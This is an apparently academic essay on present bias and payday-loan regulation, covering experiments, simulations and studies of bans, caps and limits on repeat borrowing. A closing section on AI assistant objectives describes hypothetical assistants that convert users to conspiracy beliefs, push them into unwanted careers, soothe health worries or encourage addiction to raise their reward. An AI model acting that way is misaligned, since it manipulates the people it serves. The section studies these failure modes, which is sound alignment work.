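Without the reward, people underestimated their chance of borrowing by 4 percentage points. To estimate naivety from this error, Allcott and colleagues first convert it into money. Borrowers expected the $100 reward to reduce their chance of borrowing by 20 points, or one point for every $5. The 4-point error is therefore equivalent to $20, meaning that people borrow as often as they would have expected to if borrowing cost them $20 less.

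On an average loan of $373, the fee in Indiana is about $53, so a borrower who renews will owe about $426 next time. If money is equally useful to them at all times, and β̃ is again the β they expect to have, then

β × 426 = β̃ × (426 − 20)

This gives β/β̃ = 0.95, where 1 would mean full awareness.

### From the reward to perceived present bias

How much people value the reward shows how biased they think they are. Carrera and colleagues used the same method for gym visits. A borrower who expects no present bias and has a 50% chance of earning the $100 reward expects to receive $50. Without the reward, they would have had a 30% chance of staying out of debt. The other 20 percentage points come from giving up loans they would otherwise have wanted, which costs them between $0 and $100 each time, or $50 on average. The expected cost is 0.2 × $50 = $10, so the reward is worth $40 to them.

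Borrowers actually valued it at $52. The extra $12 is what they would pay to make their future selves borrow less. If they expect a future self to ignore a share (1 − β̃) of the later cost of borrowing, then

12 = (1 − β̃) × (426 + 50) × 0.2

The 50 is the average reward forgone as the reward rises from $0 to $100. The result is β̃ = 0.87, and multiplying it by 0.95 gives β = 0.83.

These calculations don't account for risk, but the borrowers valued a coin flip at $8 less than its average payout. The reward is also risky, and people receive it when they have managed without a loan and so probably need money less. A cautious borrower with no present bias would therefore value it at less than $40, so the desire to change must account for more than $12. The largest adjustment for caution lowers β̃ to 0.76 and β to 0.74, and raises β/β̃ to 0.98. The average borrower is present-biased and largely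 aware of it under both sets of estimates.

The weakest part of this evidence is that the reward reduced borrowing by only about 4 points, not the 20 that people expected. Some may have forgotten the reward, since people claimed only 44% of the $100 gift cards they had earned. The method still works when people mispredict the effect, as long as they reported what they really believed. If they expected only half the effect they reported, the estimate of β̃ falls to 0.54.

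Allcott and colleagues treat this mistake as a reaction to an unfamiliar reward and leave it out of their measure of naivety. That is reasonable for ordinary borrowing, but a new lending rule is also unfamiliar, and borrowers who know their own habits well may misjudge how they would behave under it.

Other evidence points to present bias. *Time to Repay or Time to Delay* (Carter, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied borrowers who happened to get extra time before a loan was due. In a standard model, they should use the time to pay off more of the debt, but they didn't.

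### Experience and the experts

The average combines very different results for new and experienced borrowers. About a quarter of borrowers had taken out three or fewer loans in the past six months. They underestimated their chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points, and their β/β̃ was between 0.79 and 0.89. The others predicted correctly on average.

Experienced borrowers may be less naive because they learned from borrowing repeatedly, or because those who find it most harmful give it up. The researchers can't fully separate these explanations because they compared different people rather than following the same ones over time. But naive people tend to renew their loans more often, which by itself would make experienced borrowers look more naive, so the evidence supports learning.

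Before releasing the results, the researchers surveyed 103 experts, mostly academic economists but also regulators, congressional staff and think-tank researchers. They told the experts that borrowers had about a 70% chance of borrowing again and asked what chance the borrowers themselves would predict. The experts' average answer was 40%. Of the experts, 56% thought banning payday loans would be good for consumers, and 50% favoured a limit on repeat borrowing. Much of the disagreement about payday lending may therefore be about how well borrowers predict their own behaviour, not about which welfare standard to use.

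### What the rules do in the model

To evaluate the rules, Allcott and colleagues simulate people who choose how much to borrow and then, each payday, either repay, pay the fee and renew, or default. Repaying is harder on some paydays than others. The researchers set β at 0.74 and β̃ at 0.77, and adjust the model until the simulated borrowers renew about 80% of loans and default on 3%, as the lender's customers do.

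They judge the results by the long-run criterion. In their main version, as in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, the borrower takes out the loan before enjoying what it pays for, so the self who borrows serves as the imagined planner.

The limit on repeat borrowing requires people to repay by the third payday. In practice, such a rule would stop them from borrowing for thirty days after three loans in a row. Indiana already requires a seven-day break after five loans, but that is shorter than most pay cycles and has little effect.

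The table shows how much borrowers gain from payday loans under each rule, where 100 is what people without present bias gain when loans are capped at $500. Results depend on how quickly the value of each extra dollar borrowed falls. In the "steep" version, the last dollar of a $500 loan is worth about 37% as much as the first. In the "flat" version, it is worth about 90% as much.

| Rule | Main estimates, steep | Main estimates, flat | Experts' forecasts, flat |
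|---|---|---|---|
| Existing cap of $500 | 95.9 | 88.8 | 47.0 |
| Cap of $400 | 88.7 | 80.4 | 46.6 |
| $500 cap and limit on repeat borrowing | 97.4 | 92.8 | 88.3 |
| Ban, if people switch to loans with a 25% fee | 90.3 | 74.6 | 26.4 |
| Ban, if people have no substitute | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the main estimates, the limit adds 1.5 to 4 points, while the lower cap subtracts 7 to 8. A ban subtracts 6 to 14 points if people switch to more expensive loans, and takes away everything if they can't.

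The last column uses the β of 0.63 and β̃ of 0.86 implied by the experts' forecasts. People this naive would lose over half the benefit of the loans, and the limit would restore most of it. A ban would still leave them worse off. These simulated borrowers also renew 91% of their loans, more than real borrowers do. When the researchers adjust the rest of the model to match real behaviour, the first figure in that column rises from 47 to 94, and the limit makes almost no difference.

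### Why a ban does worse than a limit

A ban does badly because people who slightly underestimate the cost of a loan borrow only slightly too much. Suppose each dollar borrowed costs $1.50, including fees and hardship, but the borrower expects it to cost $1.35. The first dollar is worth $2.10 to them, and the value of further dollars falls by 30 cents for every $100 borrowed. They should borrow $200, but they borrow $250. The first $200 makes them $60 better off and the last $50 makes them $3.75 worse off, so a ban would leave them $56.25 worse off than borrowing $250 would.

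A ban would help this person only if the first dollar borrowed were worth less than $1.65, which is barely more than it costs. People who valued loans that little would stop borrowing if fees rose modestly. But the borrowers in Indiana expected a $100 reward to reduce their chance of borrowing by only 20 percentage points, so most of them seem to value the loans more than that.

Most of the harm from present bias comes later, when people put off repaying. Allcott and colleagues prove that, for a sophisticated borrower who renews with probability μ, present bias can multiply the total cost of repayment by at most

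1 / (1 − (1 − β)μ)

With β = 0.7 and μ = 0.75, the cost can rise by up to 29%. A sophisticated borrower takes this into account when deciding whether to borrow, so the loan can still be worthwhile, but they would be better off repaying it sooner. A limit on repeat borrowing makes them repay sooner and still lets them take out the loan.

### Does the self at the counter lose?

A rule fails the Pareto test if it makes any self worse off, whether that is the self who takes out the loan or a self who returns on payday to repay or renew it. If these selves are sophisticated, meaning that they predict the future correctly, each rule makes at least one of them worse off on a single loan. The self who is choosing can already decline to borrow, borrow less or repay today, so removing the other options cannot help that self. A ban hurts the self who wants the loan, and a lower cap hurts any self who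 wants to borrow more than it allows. A limit on repeat borrowing helps earlier selves, who want the debt repaid promptly, but hurts the self who wants to renew and can't.

The borrowers' answers fit this pattern. While 54% said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, only 28% thought a law against borrowing more than three paydays in a row would be good for them.

The limit can help every self if the borrower is naive and would otherwise renew many times. Suppose someone with β = 0.74 owes $115 on a $100 loan, and paying a dollar is equally unpleasant on any payday. Renewing once seems to cost 15 + 0.74 × 115 = $100, which is less than $115, so they renew, expecting to repay next time. But if they end up renewing three times, the true cost by the same self's preferences is 15 + 0.74 × 145 = $122. A rule requiring them to repay the $115 immediately would have made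 that self and every later self better off. If they would have renewed only once or twice, the rule makes the self who has to repay worse off. These comparisons use the number of times the borrower would actually have renewed. The self who has to repay mistakenly expects to renew only once, so by its own forecast it always loses.

This resembles the result for the fruit tree, and Caliendo and Findley (2019) extend that result to putting off unpleasant tasks. But most borrowers in the experiment predicted their own borrowing accurately. A sophisticated person in this example would repay at once if the alternative were to renew three times. If they renew anyway, repaying today is probably harder than usual.

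For these people, agreement depends on having several loans. Suppose repaying today would cause $20 of extra hardship and save $25 of later costs. The self at the counter values the saving at 0.74 × 25 = $18.50, so the limit costs it $1.50. But it would like its later selves to repay in the same situation, and it values each of those repayments at 0.74 × 5 = $3.70. One later occasion is enough for it to favour the limit. If the hardship were $24, it would take eight later occasions.

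Repeated borrowing doesn't make a ban or a lower cap more acceptable in the same way. If payday loans raise long-run utility on average, the self at the counter has more reason to object to a rule that also takes away future loans. The Pareto test doesn't necessarily support legalising payday loans where they are banned, either, because the self who has to repay would object if it got no benefit from what the loan paid for.

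### The other standards

Allcott and colleagues say that giving more weight to later selves' wish to borrow would probably strengthen the case against most regulation. That is right if we count the self who wants to renew the loan. But later selves also dislike inheriting debt, and counting that dislike can reverse the conclusion about a ban.

Suppose a loan provides an immediate benefit B, repaying it on the next payday lowers the borrower's utility by R, and the borrower has β = 0.74. Leaving δ aside, the loan is worthwhile by the long-run criterion if B is greater than R. Now consider a planner who adds the utilities of the borrowing self and the repaying self equally. If the repaying self ignores the past benefit, the total is (B − 0.74R) − R, and the planner approves only if B is greater than 1.74R. If repaying $115 lowers utility by $115, the benefit would have to be worth over $200.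 If the repaying self values the past benefit fully, a benefit of just over $100 is enough. The case for a ban could therefore depend on how much people value past consumption.

The compensation test doesn't help much here, because the future self has little to pay with. A payday borrower's next paycheck is already committed, and the only way to bring more of it forward is to borrow.

Weighting selves by connectedness gives almost the same result as the long-run criterion. At the rate of decay used earlier for fictional 20-year-olds, connectedness falls to about 0.999 after two weeks, a drop much too small to justify expensive borrowing.

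The temptation model leads to more varied results. In *High-Cost Consumer Credit*, Saldain (2025) combines a version of Gul and Pesendorfer's preferences with data on payday loans in Florida and the values the Indiana borrowers put on the reward. Saldain estimates that one-third of people who use high-cost loans have self-control problems. Lenders in the model set each person's price according to their risk of default, whereas Allcott and colleagues hold the fee fixed.

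The pricing matters because lenders offer tempted people with higher incomes enough credit to overborrow, but already restrict those with lower incomes. A legal limit on loan size improves the welfare of the higher-income group by up to 0.5% of consumption. It makes the lower-income group worse off by up to 0.1%, because it mainly stops them borrowing in emergencies. People without self-control problems also lose. On average, any limit lowers the welfare of every type of household in the model, and tight limits do the most harm.

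| Standard | Ban | Lower cap on loan size | Limit on repeat borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | Loss | Loss | Small gain if hardship is fairly steady |
| Every self must gain | Fails | Fails | Can pass for naive people who renew often, or across several loans |
| Equal weights, past ignored | May be a gain | May be a gain | Gain more often than by the long-run criterion |
| Connectedness | Loss | Loss | Same as the long-run criterion |
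| Temptation model | Loss on average | Loss on average, gain for some | Not tested |
| Opportunity standard | Loss | Loss | Loss |

The opportunity standard rejects all three rules because each one only removes options, at least if lenders don't respond by offering something new.

### What could reverse the result

How we should judge repeat borrowing depends most on how much the difficulty of repaying varies. Suppose each dollar is twice as hard to repay on a bad payday as on a normal one. Repaying $115 on a bad payday is then equivalent to repaying $230 on a normal one, while paying the $15 fee and repaying the loan on the next, normal payday is equivalent to $30 + $115 = $145. Even a person without present bias should renew the loan, and a rule that prevents this leaves them the equivalent of $85 worse off.

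Allcott and colleagues also simulate a version of this kind, in which repaying is usually either very easy or very hard. In the steep case, borrowers get 99.7 under the existing cap and 81.9 with the limit. People without present bias renew 79% of their loans in this version, compared with 42% in the main one. Both versions match how often real borrowers renew, so to tell which is right, we would need to know how often the same people would renew if they weren't biased.

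Lasting naivety could reverse the conclusion about a ban. In an earlier draft from March 2020, the researchers explain that if repayment costs hardly vary and people never learn, they keep expecting to repay next time and never do, so a ban would help them. The evidence against this is that experienced borrowers predict correctly, but only on average.

Some borrowers could also be much more biased than the average. When the researchers assume that half of all borrowers have no bias and the other half have a β of 0.48, welfare under the existing cap falls from 88.8 to 76.3 in the flat case. That implies about 53 for the biased half, so even they gain from the loans on average. The limit raises overall welfare to 92.5, which makes this one of the stronger cases for it.

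The timing of the benefit matters less. If people enjoy what they buy immediately, they borrow more than the planner would like, but the ranking of the rules stays the same with the main estimates. In one extreme case, with immediate benefits and the experts' original forecasts in the flat version, a lower cap raises welfare from 32.2 to 38.8, but the limit on repeat borrowing raises it to 82.8.

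The model also takes people's need for loans as given. If a limit led people to take out more but shorter loans, it would do less good than the model predicts. If a ban led them to build up savings, it would do less harm, though the researchers find no sign that households hold more cash in states with bans. People may need the loans partly because they overspent earlier, and the model doesn't count that overspending as part of the problem. The results assume that existing caps and fee-disclosure rules stay in place, so they don't support removing either.

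The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. In the March 2020 draft, the researchers estimated from the same experiment that borrowers get 98% of the benefit that unbiased people would, and that a limit on repeat borrowing would bring small gains at best. Six months later, they revised the 98% to between 89% and 96% and were more hopeful about the limit. They advise against relying on the exact numbers. Both versions support their case against a ban, but the case for a limit depends on how often borrowers renew because they can't afford to repay.

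## Comparing the model with what loan bans and caps have done

The simulations built on the Indiana experiment imply that a ban on payday loans makes the average borrower worse off. Many states have banned or restricted these loans, and economists have compared how people fared with and without them. Some found that the loans harm people and others found that losing access to them does, but none measured welfare directly.

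### Living within reach of a lender

Melzer (2011), in *The Real Costs of Credit Access*, studied households in Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, which all prohibited payday lending. Some lived close enough to the border to drive to a state that allowed it and get a loan there. Melzer counted a household as having access if the centre of its county was within 25 miles of such a state, and looked at families with incomes between $15,000 and $50,000, who take out most payday loans.

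Families with access were 5.0 percentage points more likely to have had difficulty paying their mortgage, rent or utility bills in the past year, compared with an average of 20.3%. Adults in these families were 4.5 points more likely to have put off medical care, dental care or a prescription, compared with an average of 17.9%.

Border counties might differ in other ways, so Melzer ran two checks. Access made no detectable difference to families richer or poorer than typical borrowers, who rarely use payday loans. Before lenders opened across the border, families in these counties had no more trouble with bills than families elsewhere, but they may already have been postponing more care. The result for bills is therefore more reliable than the result for care.

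The size of the effect is harder to accept. Melzer didn't know which families borrowed and assumed that about 10% did. For the average across all families to rise by 5 points, borrowing would have to raise the chance of trouble with bills by 50 points among those who borrowed. If 16% borrowed, which is Melzer's estimate for states with legal lending, the increase would still have to be 31 points. Yet only about 40% of payday borrowers pay $500 or more a year in fees. Bank fees may explain part of the effect, since Melzer reports that banks charge more for bounced checks where payday loans are available.

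In *Consumer Borrowing After Payday Loan Bans*, Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff (2016) compared changes across states. Arizona, Montana and New Hampshire ended payday lending between national surveys in 2009 and 2011 by capping interest at 36% a year. At that rate, a lender earns about $1.38 on a two-week loan of $100, instead of the usual $15, so the cap works as a ban. Illinois adopted the same cap in 2021.

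After the bans, the share of people whose household had used a payday loan in the past year fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 88%. The share using pawnshops rose by 1.6 percentage points, and the share using any kind of high-cost loan in the survey hardly changed. People did not switch to credit cards. Banks closed slightly more accounts, which they usually do after repeated overdrafts, but the increase was significant only at the 10% level.

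Arizona accounts for most of these findings, and Bhutta and colleagues detect no effects when they exclude it. The survey recorded whether people borrowed but not how much. An average pawn loan is about $100, compared with $375 for a payday loan. Borrowing $100 for a month costs about $20 with a pawn loan and would cost $30 with two payday loans in a row. People who switched to pawn loans may therefore have borrowed less and paid a lower price, though they risked losing whatever they had pawned.

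The real bans seem to fall between the two that Allcott and colleagues simulated, one with an expensive substitute for payday loans and one with none. Even if every new pawnshop customer was a former payday borrower, these customers would make up only 57% of the people who stopped using payday loans. The people who switched to pawnshops found a cheaper substitute than the simulated one, and the others may not have found any.

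### Just above and just below a cutoff

Payday lenders often approve anyone whose credit score is above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it are nearly alike, so if they fare differently afterwards, the loan is probably the reason.

Skiba and Tobacman (2019), in *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?*, matched 145,159 first-time applicants at a Texas lender to court records. Among applicants fairly close to the score cutoff, they estimate that scoring above it raised the share who filed for bankruptcy within a year by 2.3 points, from a base of 1.9%. They got this estimate by fitting a separate curve to the data on each side of the cutoff. But the raw one-year filing rates in the same group differ by only 0.2 points (1.86% below the cutoff and 2.06% above it). Other ways of fitting the data give effects smaller than 2.3 points, and Skiba and Tobacman settle on an increase of about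 one point.

Approval for a $300 payday loan led to about five more applications and $298 more in fees over the next year. Skiba and Tobacman calculate that those fees would add about 7% to the yearly interest on the debts that applicants listed when they filed for bankruptcy. They think this was enough to tip some people who were already struggling into bankruptcy. The typical approved borrower owed this lender nothing by the time they filed, so they weren't filing to escape the payday loan.

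Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, used records of about 99% of the payday loans made in the United Kingdom in 2012 and 2013 to see whether people rejected by one lender borrowed from another. First-time applicants just above a lender's approval cutoff were 45 percentage points more likely than those just below it to get a loan from any lender within a week.

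The loans made borrowers slightly less likely to default on other debts or exceed their overdraft limits, but only for three months at most. Between six and twelve months after the loan, borrowers were 31 percentage points more likely to miss a payment on other credit, an increase of about two-thirds, and 13 percentage points more likely to exceed an overdraft limit.

These borrowers applied for more credit cards and personal loans rather than using payday loans in their place, and after six to twelve months their balances on this other credit were about 65% higher. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that approval encouraged people to apply elsewhere, or that other lenders approached them. Some of the payments they missed may therefore have been on debts they would not have taken on without a payday loan.

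### Before and after a cap

In July 2007, Oregon limited the charge on a payday loan to $10 per $100 and required lenders to give borrowers at least 31 days to repay, according to CU Times' *Industry financed study questions payday interest* (2008). Lenders had previously charged at least $15 per $100 for two weeks. A present-biased borrower should gain from a cheaper loan with more time to repay it, if lenders still offer it. But less than a quarter of Oregon's payday outlets remained a year later.

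Zinman (2010), in *Restricting consumer credit access*, surveyed payday borrowers in Oregon and neighbouring Washington before and after Oregon's cap. Borrowing fell in Oregon relative to Washington, and Bhutta and colleagues put the drop in payday loan use at about 30%. Some former borrowers overdrew their bank accounts or paid bills late instead. People in Oregon also rated their own finances as worse than before. Zinman concluded that the cap harmed borrowers on average, at least in the short run. Payday lenders partly funded the work through a research foundation, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

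Morgan, Strain and Seblani found that, across many states, banks returned more checks and earned more from overdraft fees after loan bans. In some of their comparisons, fewer people filed for Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which a court sets up a repayment plan. But in those comparisons people also complained more about lenders and debt collectors.

On the other side, Baugh (2016), in *Payday borrowing and household outcomes*, studied households that lost access to payday loans. Where payday lending was illegal, which made another lender hard to find, these households bounced 17% fewer checks and spent 3% more on consumption than comparable households. Households that stop paying loan fees have more to spend on other things. The gains were still substantial after more than a year.

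Comparing the years before and after a law can mislead if legislators passed it because borrowers were already getting into trouble. *Regulating credit* (2025) reduces this problem by studying court rulings and lawsuits that unexpectedly subjected nonbank lenders to existing interest caps. The lenders made fewer loans and adjusted their prices. Regulators also began to supervise these lenders more closely, so the caps may not have caused the whole change.

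### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from treating a bounced check as a sign of what the customer wanted. Melzer and Morgan (2012), in *Competition in a Consumer Loan Market*, found that banks and credit unions lower both overdraft fees and overdraft limits where payday loans are prohibited. With lower limits, they bounce checks they would previously have covered. More bounced checks after a ban may therefore mean that banks became stricter, not that customers replaced payday loans with overdrafts.

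The researchers also studied different people over different lengths of time.

| Research | People studied | When measured | Apparent effect of access to payday loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melzer | All moderate-income families in an area | Over the past year | More trouble with bills |
| Skiba and Tobacman | First-time applicants near a cutoff | One and two years later | More bankruptcies |
| Gathergood and colleagues | First-time applicants near a cutoff | Each month for about a year | Brief relief, then more missed payments |
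| Zinman | People already using payday loans | Soon after the cap | Better view of their own finances |
| Baugh | Households that lost access | For over a year | More bounced checks, lower consumption |

The British results suggest why the timing of a survey matters. If a loan brings relief for a couple of months and trouble afterwards, people who lose access to loans will go without the relief before they benefit from avoiding the trouble. A survey soon after a cap would then make the cap look worse than it is.

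The choice of borrowers may matter even more. Both cutoff studies measure the effect on first-time applicants who barely qualified for a loan. In the Indiana experiment, only the least experienced borrowers mispredicted their borrowing on average. Payday loans could therefore harm newcomers with poor credit and still benefit the average customer, whom the simulations represent. Gathergood and colleagues found less harm among applicants with higher credit scores, but that comparison is more prone to bias because it uses people far from the cutoff.

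Whether a payday loan helps or harms someone may also depend on whether they borrow in an emergency or in an ordinary month. Dobridge (2016) used detailed data on household spending and found that access to payday loans helps people keep up their consumption during temporary distress. Gathergood and colleagues cite similar evidence from Morse (2011) about people coping with natural disasters.

### From missed bills to welfare

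Missed bills are evidence about how the later selves, who have to repay, fare, but not about how much the borrower needed the money when taking out the loan. Melzer acknowledges that the border comparison cannot determine whether payday loans raise or lower welfare.

Suppose a $100 loan costs $115 to repay and, as in the British results, raises the chance of a later missed payment by 31 percentage points. If missing a payment is as bad as losing $200, the expected later cost is $115 + $62 = $177. A borrower with β = 0.74 counts only $131 of that, so they borrow whenever having the money now is worth more than $131 to them. By the long-run criterion, they should borrow only if it is worth more than $177.

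A person who needs the money to keep the electricity on might value it at $250 and come out $73 ahead. Another might value it at $150 and end up $27 worse off. Both would take out the loan and be equally likely to miss a payment later, so an economist who saw only their credit records could not tell which of them the loan had helped.

Applying the other standards requires the same missing information. The loan still fails the Pareto test if the repaying self gets nothing from the earlier spending. A planner who gives the borrowing and repaying selves equal weight, and assumes that the repaying self ignores the past, would approve the loan only if it was worth more than $131 + $177 = $308 on the day of borrowing. That planner would refuse the loan even to the person whose electricity was about to be cut off. Weighting by connectedness again gives nearly the same result as the long-run criterion.

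Bhutta and colleagues offer a little evidence about how much borrowers needed the loans. Before and after the bans, 44% of users of high-cost loans said they borrowed for basic living expenses, and only 5% for luxuries. After a ban, people became more likely to use such loans to make up for lost income and less likely to use them for luxuries, childcare and some other expenses. This suggests that bans mainly stopped less urgent borrowing, which would make the bans less harmful, but childcare can be urgent too.

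Bankruptcy is also ambiguous, because it can free people from debts they could never have repaid. But Skiba and Tobacman found that most of the additional filings were Chapter 13 cases that courts later dismissed, usually because the person fell behind on the repayment plan. These people missed out on most of the benefits of bankruptcy.

The missed payments do show a gap in the evidence for the model. Allcott and colleagues checked whether borrowers could predict their payday borrowing, but not whether they could predict trouble with their other bills. In the example above, a borrower who expected no missed payments would count only 0.74 × 115 = $85 of the later cost. They would borrow mistakenly whenever the money was worth between $85 and $177 to them, rather than only between $131 and $177. An experimenter could test for this by asking new borrowers to predict their missed payments and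 then checking their credit records.

None of the three standards includes losses to people other than the borrower. Melzer (2018), in *Spillovers from Costly Credit*, found that low-income households near payday lenders were more likely to use food assistance and to fall behind on child support. A regulator should count the losses to taxpayers and children even if all of the borrower's selves gain.

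### Rules in the United States

Federal regulators have restricted payday lending less than many states have. The Department of Defense banned payday loans to members of the military in 2007. In 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for household credit, issued a rule requiring lenders to check that a borrower could afford to repay. The bureau suspended that requirement before lenders had to comply, and revoked it in 2020.

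An affordability check is based on a borrower's income and expenses, so it would not address present bias directly. Someone who can afford to repay may still put it off. But the check could protect people who wrongly expect to be able to pay their other bills, which a limit on repeat borrowing might not do.

States have made most of the other rules. Marginal Revolution's *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021) quotes Allcott and colleagues' count of 18 states with bans. Bhutta and colleagues cite a 2015 count of 25 states that limited how many times a borrower could renew a loan. Such limits are closer than bans to the rule that did best in the simulations.

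There is much less evidence about those limits than about bans. Bhutta and colleagues report that Carter (2015) found payday borrowers were more likely to use pawnshops as well if their state did not limit renewals. Carter thinks they were pawning possessions to pay the fee for another two weeks. If so, a limit on renewals may also reduce other borrowing, whereas a ban seems to lead some people to use pawnshops instead. But states that limit renewals may differ in other ways, and this comparison doesn't show how people who could no longer renew got through the month.

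## Writing a standard into an AI assistant's objective

A user can tell an AI assistant what they want, but the assistant still has to choose between the user's selves when their wishes conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food.

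Developers train such an assistant to maximise a score, called its objective. Whoever writes the objective decides, intentionally or not, which of Alice's selves counts.

### A user who can change

Most training methods assume that a user has a single, fixed reward function, meaning a rule that scores what the assistant does. Carroll and colleagues instead model the user as having a separate reward function for each cognitive state. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the user's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The assistant's actions can change both the outside world and the user's next cognitive state.

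Let R(m, t) be the score that a user in state m gives to what happens in period t. A user in one state can score periods they spend in another state, so Alice can have a view today about what the assistant should do for her next week, when she is hungrier.

In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

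| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score per period | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob's score per period | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a believer, but once he is a believer he always wants to see it, even if he stops believing. So no policy (a rule for what the assistant does in each situation) is best by both reward functions.

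### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, m(t) is the user's actual state in period t, H is the end of the interaction, and Σ is the sum over all periods.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Whose view it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R(m(0), t) | The self who made the plan |
| Real-time reward | Σ R(m(t), t) | Each present self, judging its own period |
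| Myopic reward | R(m(t), t) for the current period only | The present self alone |
| Final reward | Σ R(m(H), t) | The last self, in hindsight |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(p, t), where p is one chosen state | A chosen self, such as the long-run planner |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ R(n(t), t), where n(t) is the state the user would have been in without the assistant | The selves who would have existed anyway |
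| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(m(t), t), provided the user's states develop as they would have without the assistant | Each present self, left uninfluenced |
| ParetoUD | No total; every state the user could reach must score the policy at least as high as inaction | All selves, each with a veto |

Under initial reward, the assistant would keep to Alice's first instructions. It would also protect the original Bob from conversion, since he scores three periods of conspiracy theories at −300 and three periods of inaction at 30. But if Bob is already a believer when the assistant learns his preferences, the assistant will keep him one, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

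Initial reward can also give the assistant a reason to change the user. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. The assistant encourages him until he becomes a poet, then keeps him working as one even though he is miserable, because that is what his earlier self wanted.

Under real-time reward, converting Bob scores −100 in the first period and 100 in each later one, for a total of 100 over three periods, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for users who can change once and cannot change back. If the user's average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be otherwise, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

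Maximising real-time reward can even lead an assistant to do something that every self opposes. Suppose that in the user's original state, inaction scores 5 and interference scores 0. Interference moves the user into a state where inaction scores 25 and interference scores 20. The user prefers inaction in both states. But over three periods, inaction earns 15, while interfering twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. In the β-δ model, a change that made every self worse off always lowered W, but only because the change did not affect which selves existed.

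Final reward judges outcomes in hindsight, using only the last self's opinion. This would be sensible if people changed only by becoming wiser, but the assistant can raise its score by choosing who the last self will be. Converting Bob raises the score even in a single period, because the converted Bob scores his conversion at 100, while the original Bob would have scored inaction at 10. Similarly, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's later satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health instead of helping her eat better, leaving her content with a diet that would have horrified her earlier self.

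A myopic assistant has no incentive to change the user for the sake of later rewards, but it may still do so as a side effect. For example, it may show a misleading headline because its objective includes the immediate click but not the later loss of the reader's trust. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon can also allow a system to learn strategies that encourage addiction.

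The long-run criterion is a form of privileged reward in which the planner is the chosen self. Somebody has to choose that self, and the poet's case shows that the assistant can have a reason to change the user even when the self used to judge outcomes is fixed.

Natural shifts reward avoids locking in the first self's views, but the assistant can't aim to help the user develop better ones. The assistant would still push the poet into misery. Constrained real-time reward rules out any influence on how the user develops, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the best remaining policy is to do nothing.

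Developers already use some objectives similar to these. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to using real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is close to using final reward, or myopic reward if each answer counts as a separate period. Carroll and colleagues stress that these comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions.

### When every self has a veto

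ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability", resembles the economists' test that every self must gain. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as inaction when judged from every state the user could reach. Among these policies, the assistant must choose one that cannot be made better as judged from one state without becoming worse as judged from another.

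ParetoUD does allow some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every possible Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. But it must leave Bob alone, because the original Bob vetoes any conversion. Carroll and colleagues tabulate the best policies for five examples, and in four of them ParetoUD leads to inaction or its equivalent.

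In the remaining example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. All his possible selves prefer this to inaction, so ParetoUD approves it. Carroll and colleagues call the example somewhat implausible and find the result hard to assess. Still, the example shows that a manipulation can pass a test that requires every self to agree.

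The fruit tree shows how ParetoUD treats present bias. Suppose an assistant can lock the fruit away until it is ripe. The only cognitive states are the owner's selves, who have β = 0.4 and do not care about the past. The results are the same as for the locked gate. Over two days, the day-1 self vetoes the lock, so the assistant may not use it. Over three days, every self gains, so the assistant must lock up both fruits rather than do nothing.

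Most of the other objectives would lock up the fruit in both versions. Real-time reward gives the same result as the long-run criterion here, because each self gives its own day full weight and applies β only to later days. The myopic assistant would leave the fruit unlocked on day 1, since that scores 0.5 that day and locking it up scores 0. The result also depends on how developers collect feedback. If the owner gives the lock a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on day 1, that rating covers the whole decision with β included, and an assistant that maximised it would open the lock.

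For Alice, the result depends on what would happen without the assistant. If she would order the fast food through another app anyway, she eats the same meal whether the assistant orders it or refuses, so ParetoUD permits both. If a refusal would stop her, her hungry self vetoes the refusal. If she could get the food only through the assistant, her earlier self vetoes the order. As with the fruit, ParetoUD might permit a policy of refusing every night even where it would not permit a single refusal.

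### Changing the self who judges

An AI assistant can change what its user is able to do, as a locked gate changes what its owner can eat. It can also change what the user wants, and therefore which self will later judge the result.

Suppose the assistant can persuade the fruit owner that unripe fruit is delicious, so that each unripe fruit is worth 1.5 to them. Over two days, real-time reward is 1.5 if the assistant persuades them and 1 if it locks the fruit away, so an assistant maximising real-time reward would persuade them. Natural shifts reward would still be higher for locking the fruit away, because the selves who would have existed without the persuasion value the unripe fruit at only 1/2.

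This ability affects ParetoUD even if the assistant never uses it, because the persuaded owner is now a self who could exist and so has a veto. Over three days, the persuaded day-1 self would value eating early at 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 and waiting at 0.8. Under ParetoUD, the assistant can therefore no longer lock the fruit away, even though all the selves who would otherwise exist want it to. In general, ParetoUD allows an assistant to do less for people when it has more ways of changing them.

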